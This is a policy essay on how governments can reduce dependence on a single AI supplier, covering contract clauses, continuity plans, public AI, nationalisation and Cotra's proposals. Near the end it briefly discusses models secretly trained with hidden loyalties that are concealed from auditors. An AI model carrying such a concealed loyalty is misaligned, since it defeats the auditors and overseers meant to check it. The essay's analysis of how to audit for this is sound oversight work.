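In May 2026 Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, promised that the military would never again depend on one AI model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). The Pentagon had recently made deals with eight leading AI developers. An executive at Oracle, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, said officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers.

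Signing a deal doesn't shorten the wait for a model to be running on the right network. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only on August 31.

Keeping a second supplier ready costs money even if nobody uses it. The hypothetical agency with no approved replacement would lose $520 million by removing its supplier, while the one with a second supplier would lose $130 million. If the second supplier cost $5 million a month to keep ready, an agency would spend $60 million a year to cut the loss from each switch by $390 million. Counting only that saving, the arrangement pays for itself if the agency expects to switch at least once every six and a half years. The agency could also credibly threaten to switch, so it might never have to.

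The agency should also rehearse switching to the second model. It could run a tenth of its work on that model all year and turn the main one off for a day each quarter. This would reveal software that works with only one model, and staff would learn what mistakes the second model makes before they had to rely on it. Giving both models the same tasks would also show how well the second could replace the first. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had adequately replaced Claude.

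An agency can switch suppliers more easily if it owns what it has built around the model. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires contract terms that reduce the risk of getting stuck with one supplier. These terms can require the supplier to pass on technical knowledge, let the agency move data and models elsewhere, and give it rights to code written under the contract. But the memo exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems, which is where the government depended most on Claude. A provision for intelligence agencies in an annual defence bill calls for template contract terms with similar aims but doesn't require anyone to use them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*.

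Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that used Claude, but Palantir owns it. They want the government to start by rebuilding its own data systems, accepting the upfront costs and some inefficiency. This seems a sensible place to start, because a model goes out of date within months, while the Pentagon kept Maven even after changing the model inside it.

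Having several suppliers does nothing to stop abuse by the state, and may make it easier, because a buyer with eight suppliers can drop any company that asks to limit how its AI is used. Michael described the eight deals as a promise to allow "all lawful use cases".

### Keeping a service running during a dispute

Standard US government contracts already require contractors to keep working during a contract dispute. But that duty ends when the contract does, and it may not bind an AI developer whose model the government uses through another company's product.

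In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a much stronger clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose until the contract ended. It also barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Companies objected, and a revision in June limited the licence to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The revision also added companion clauses that would extend duties to the model's developer and others behind the main contractor.

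The March draft asked suppliers to make a "reasonable effort" to let agencies try a new model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. Thirty days might be enough for a routine upgrade, but the Pentagon took seven months to change suppliers.

A better clause would keep the service running for up to a year on the terms that applied before the dispute. This would prevent the company from cutting off the agency, and the agency from using the dispute to remove the company's limits. Suppliers would probably charge more for this commitment. They would also need an exception for dangerous faults. Someone independent would have to decide whether a fault was real, because a company could otherwise invent one to leave.

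### Continuity rules from banking

A contract is little help if the supplier runs out of money. Bank regulators have worked on this problem since the 2008 crisis, and the largest American banks must now file resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan lists the operations the economy could not easily do without, such as processing payments. It also shows which part of the bank runs each operation and what staff, computers, contracts and cash that part needs.

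Most of the largest banks plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy if they fail. Its shareholders and lenders take the losses, while the subsidiaries that serve customers stay open with money the parent has set aside. Regulators can reject a plan, restrict the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest banks.

A resolution plan gives a government an alternative to a bailout, but the government may not use it. When Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan ready but instead arranged a takeover by UBS, with public guarantees.

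Banks also rely on technology companies, which don't file these plans. Under rules in force since January 2025, the British Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must then test its resilience, report serious incidents and plan for the end of its services. Regulators can restrict its sales to financial firms but cannot fine it, so their strongest penalty would hurt the banks they are trying to protect. In January 2026 a committee of MPs complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

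The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. When a bank buys technology for an important function, the Act requires the contract to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps working while the bank replaces it. European supervisors can also inspect the most critical suppliers. If one refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. At the maximum rate, a company with an annual turnover of $30 billion would pay about $820,000 a day, or $150 million over six months. The fine would not interrupt service to its customers. The supervisors' first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

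Both sets of rules protect only the financial sector. An equivalent plan for an AI company would have to cover hospitals, armies and public agencies too, and would contain:

- a list of services whose loss would do serious harm, including those that customers reach through another company's product, and how long each customer would need to replace them;
- the model files, software, chips and security-cleared engineers that each service needs;
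- an operator that has agreed to take over, perhaps a cloud company that already hosts the model, and that practises doing so every year;
- computing contracts that continue for a fixed period after bankruptcy, and a reserve to pay for them;
- a secure copy of each model, which the operator would receive only under conditions agreed in advance.

The reserve would probably be the largest expense. The hypothetical company whose models cost more to run than its customers paid would need $3 billion to cover six months, which should be long enough for many customers to move. The arrangement could not be permanent, because nobody would be training new models.

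The plan's second copy of a model would give thieves another target. Its official list of essential AI companies could also make lenders expect a government rescue, as the Comptroller's remarks about the eleven largest banks did in 1984. To reduce that risk, the plan should state that shareholders and lenders will take losses before the government spends anything.

### Treating AI companies as utilities

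Sitaraman and Pascal's 2024 Vanderbilt University paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, proposes regulating powerful AI companies the way the United States has long regulated railways and telephone networks. One rule would require companies to serve every customer on equal terms. A cloud company could not refuse to rent computing power to a rival AI developer or overcharge it, so more developers might survive, which would give the government more replacements to choose from.

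The duty to serve everyone is harder to apply when the product is an AI model. Anthropic could perhaps keep a ban on mass surveillance that applied to every customer, but it might have trouble justifying looser terms for the military. A strict duty would also have made it unlawful for Anthropic to limit Mythos at first to defensive cybersecurity work. American railways are under a similar duty and generally have to carry chlorine gas, even if they would rather not risk a leak. A rule for AI would need to let companies turn away dangerous customers, and a regulator would have to check that they weren't using safety as an excuse to exclude competitors.

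Sitaraman and Pascal also suggest stopping companies from combining chip making, cloud services and model development. Google does all three, so it would have to break up. American law once similarly stopped railways from owning the coal they carried, because a railway with its own mine could charge other mines so much for transport that they went out of business.

Separating cloud companies from AI developers would remove a cloud company's reason to favour its own models, but it could also leave the government with fewer suppliers. Amazon and Google have put billions into Anthropic, and a rule against owning stakes in developers would cut off that source of funding. The rule looks safer now that Anthropic can sell shares to the public, but a new developer might still struggle to find other investors willing to risk as much.

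Utility regulators can end up protecting the company they regulate. In 1955 the Federal Communications Commission agreed with AT&T that telephone customers could not attach a cup-like device to the mouthpiece for privacy. A court overturned the decision the next year. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that regulation helped fund the inventions of AT&T's Bell Labs. That may be right, but customers who disliked AT&T's service still couldn't switch to another provider.

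### Publicly owned computing and models

Sitaraman and Pascal also propose that the government own data centres, train models and employ the people who run them. It would then have an alternative if a supplier became unreasonable. Its engineers could also judge whether a contractor's product was any good, which would help even if the government kept buying most of its AI.

Critics say that public AI would cost too much, that the government can't hire or innovate fast enough, and that it would duplicate what companies already do. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that public AI would work alongside private AI and meet needs that companies underfund, such as safety research. They cite the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. These examples show that a government can pay for fast innovation, but they are weaker evidence that it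 can do the work itself, because private companies built most of the Apollo hardware and developed the vaccines.

The cost objection to public AI has become stronger. In 2023, the security technologist Schneier argued in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* that governments could afford to train large models. One training run cost more than $100 million at the time. Sitaraman and Pascal mention a budget request of $455 million for an AI programme at the Energy Department. In early 2026, Anthropic spent that much on research computing about every eight and a half days.

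A modest public option, such as an open-weight model running on government machines, could still be useful as a backup. Suppose it did the work 80% as well as the supplier's system, and the hypothetical agency with no approved replacement could switch to it immediately. The agency would lose $60 million of value during the six-month wait instead of $300 million. The total cost of removing its supplier would fall from $520 million to $280 million, just below the $300 million it would gain from compliance. The threat to remove the supplier would be credible, provided the agency's share of the backup cost less than $20 million. Several agencies could share one system to keep the cost down.

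But an agency with its own model has no supplier that might object to surveillance. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge the US government's record of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, and they want strict privacy rules and independent oversight to accompany public AI. Those protections would have to be in place before an agency started using the system, because afterward it would have reason to resist them.

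### Nationalising a failed company

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Schneier and Sanders (August 2026), proposes that the government take over the two companies if they fail and split each in two. Each company's research would continue in something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. Its computing would become a locally or regionally owned utility with regulated prices.

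They oppose generous payments to executives or investors, so their plan is compatible with Scherer's call to refuse bailouts. A government could also buy a bankrupt company's models and equipment from its creditors, which would avoid most of the legal limits on seizure. The condition has not been met, though, since Anthropic held a record share sale three months after the essay appeared.

The strongest reason for a government to buy a failed AI company is to keep its service running. The price might be low, but the government would also take on any operating losses that had made the company fail. Schneier and Sanders would bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay and let those who disliked it leave. Many would probably leave if other companies were still hiring, and the government might then own models it couldn't improve.

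Governments also tend to regulate themselves poorly. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared public and private facilities under American clean air and drinking water laws. The public facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. One reason is that a fine on a public utility falls on the taxpayers or customers it serves, as would a fine on a public AI company.

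The more serious objection is that one government would control both the models and the police. A private company can refuse to help with surveillance, as Anthropic did, but a government laboratory would have to follow lawful orders. Several readers of Schneier's blog did not trust the current administration, or any administration, with that power. Regional ownership of the data centres would help a little, because a president could not simply order a state-owned data centre to run something. But one federal laboratory would still decide how to train the models.

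### A partnership among allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together with private companies. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and researchers, and get access to the results. Companies would take part because they could profit. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market value would cost trillions.

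Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. A national project ranks worst for misuse because it concentrates so much power in one government. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

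The partnership would help countries that have no frontier company by giving them a contractual right to the models. It is less clear how far it would restrain Washington. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they objected. The Netherlands could make a strong threat to withdraw because the most advanced chips require ASML's machines, but the threat would be much weaker from a country that contributes only money.

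Cost is another problem. Belfield compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and became notorious for delays and overspending. In a later phase the partnership would absorb the remaining frontier projects, which would leave its members with no other supplier.

### Selling the models that companies keep for themselves

Cotra's two proposals address the danger that one company will pull far ahead of everyone else. One would require AI companies to offer any model they use internally for sale to anyone. Governments and rivals could then see what the newest models can do and use them for defence.

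A rule that forced AI companies to sell their strongest internal models to anyone would let criminals buy them too. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly think those models at their own companies are unsafe to release, so the rule could do more harm than the secrecy it ended.

A company could also comply by not using the model at all. If it thought a model too dangerous to sell, it would have to stop using that model to write code or design its successor. On this reading, the rule would slow down the companies with the most dangerous models. But a company has to run a model to find its flaws, so the rule would need an exception for safety testing. Inspectors would then have to check that the company wasn't labeling ordinary research as safety testing.

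Selling only to approved buyers would be safer. Government testers, security teams and competing developers could get access before the public, under strict conditions. This would lose some of the benefit, because somebody would have to choose the buyers and might favour friends. The rule would also have to cover prices and computing power. Otherwise, a company could charge a million dollars a question, or sell slow access while its own researchers used thousands of copies at full speed.

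One bill before Congress would place evaluators inside the companies, which is safer than forced sales if officials mainly want to know what unreleased models can do. Forced sales are worth the risk only if governments need the leading model itself, not just knowledge of what it can do, to defend against a dangerous lead.

### Models that obey the law

Cotra also proposes training models to obey the law instead of the company that made them. Companies would need internal controls so that nobody, including the chief executive, could secretly train a model to do otherwise. If the training worked, a model would refuse to help its maker hack a regulator, and it might also refuse an illegal order from an official.

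A law-abiding model would not refuse a bad order that was lawful. It could help agencies track people with purchased location data, for example. The law is also often unclear. Two courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic to punish it for its speech, and a model asked to enforce the blacklisting would have had to guess which court was right. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, thinks it more likely that governments will take control of AI companies and influence what the models are trained to value. A government that could do this might define "the law" as whatever its own lawyers had approved.

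Cotra would have a third party check compliance with both proposals. Checking what a company sells is fairly easy, but finding a secret loyalty in a model is hard, because whoever put it there would have trained the model to hide it. METR did not think Anthropic's methods could confidently rule out even accidental misalignment. An auditor would therefore have to examine the training data and the records of who changed what, as well as the finished model. Requiring two people to approve every training run would take little effort and make a secret change harder, though not impossible.

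### How the proposals conflict

| Arrangement | What it helps with most | Main cost | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approved suppliers | Time to replace | Standby contracts and rehearsals | Officials can drop any supplier that sets limits |
| Continued service during a dispute | Cost of interruption | Higher prices | A company must keep serving a customer it distrusts |
| Continuity plan | Cost of interruption, knowledge | A cash reserve and yearly tests | Stolen models, lenders who expect a rescue |
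| Duty to serve all equally | Time to replace | A regulator to settle disputes | Dangerous customers get access |
| Separate business lines | Time to replace | Breaking up companies | Less money for new developers |
| Public backup model | Cost of interruption, knowledge | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | No supplier to object to surveillance |
| Nationalising a failed company | Cost of interruption | Running losses and departing staff | One government controls models and police |
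| Allied partnership | Abuse by a single state | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No other supplier at the frontier |
| Sale of internal models | Knowledge, time to replace | Vetting buyers | Unsafe models reach the public |
| Models that obey the law | Abuse by a company, and some abuse by the state | Audits of training | Obedience to bad laws |

Having more suppliers makes each one easier to replace but all of them harder to supervise. Twice as many companies would need twice as many government evaluators, who may be hard to find. Adding developers also creates more places where someone could steal a model, and closer competition leaves each company less time for safety testing. Officials could ease this conflict by sending evaluators only to companies at the frontier, since a backup supplier running a well-studied older model would need much less attention.

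A right to continued service conflicts with a company's right to refuse. If a supplier must keep working for a year after a dispute, it can't quickly stop a use that its contract allows but it thinks is wrong. That is easier to accept if Congress has already restricted surveillance, because the company's refusal would no longer be one of the few protections people have against it.

The duty to serve everyone and the requirement to sell internal models both conflict with cautious release. A regulator could allow delays for safety, but without evaluators inside the company, it would have to take the company's word that a model was dangerous. It therefore makes sense to hire the evaluators before imposing either rule.
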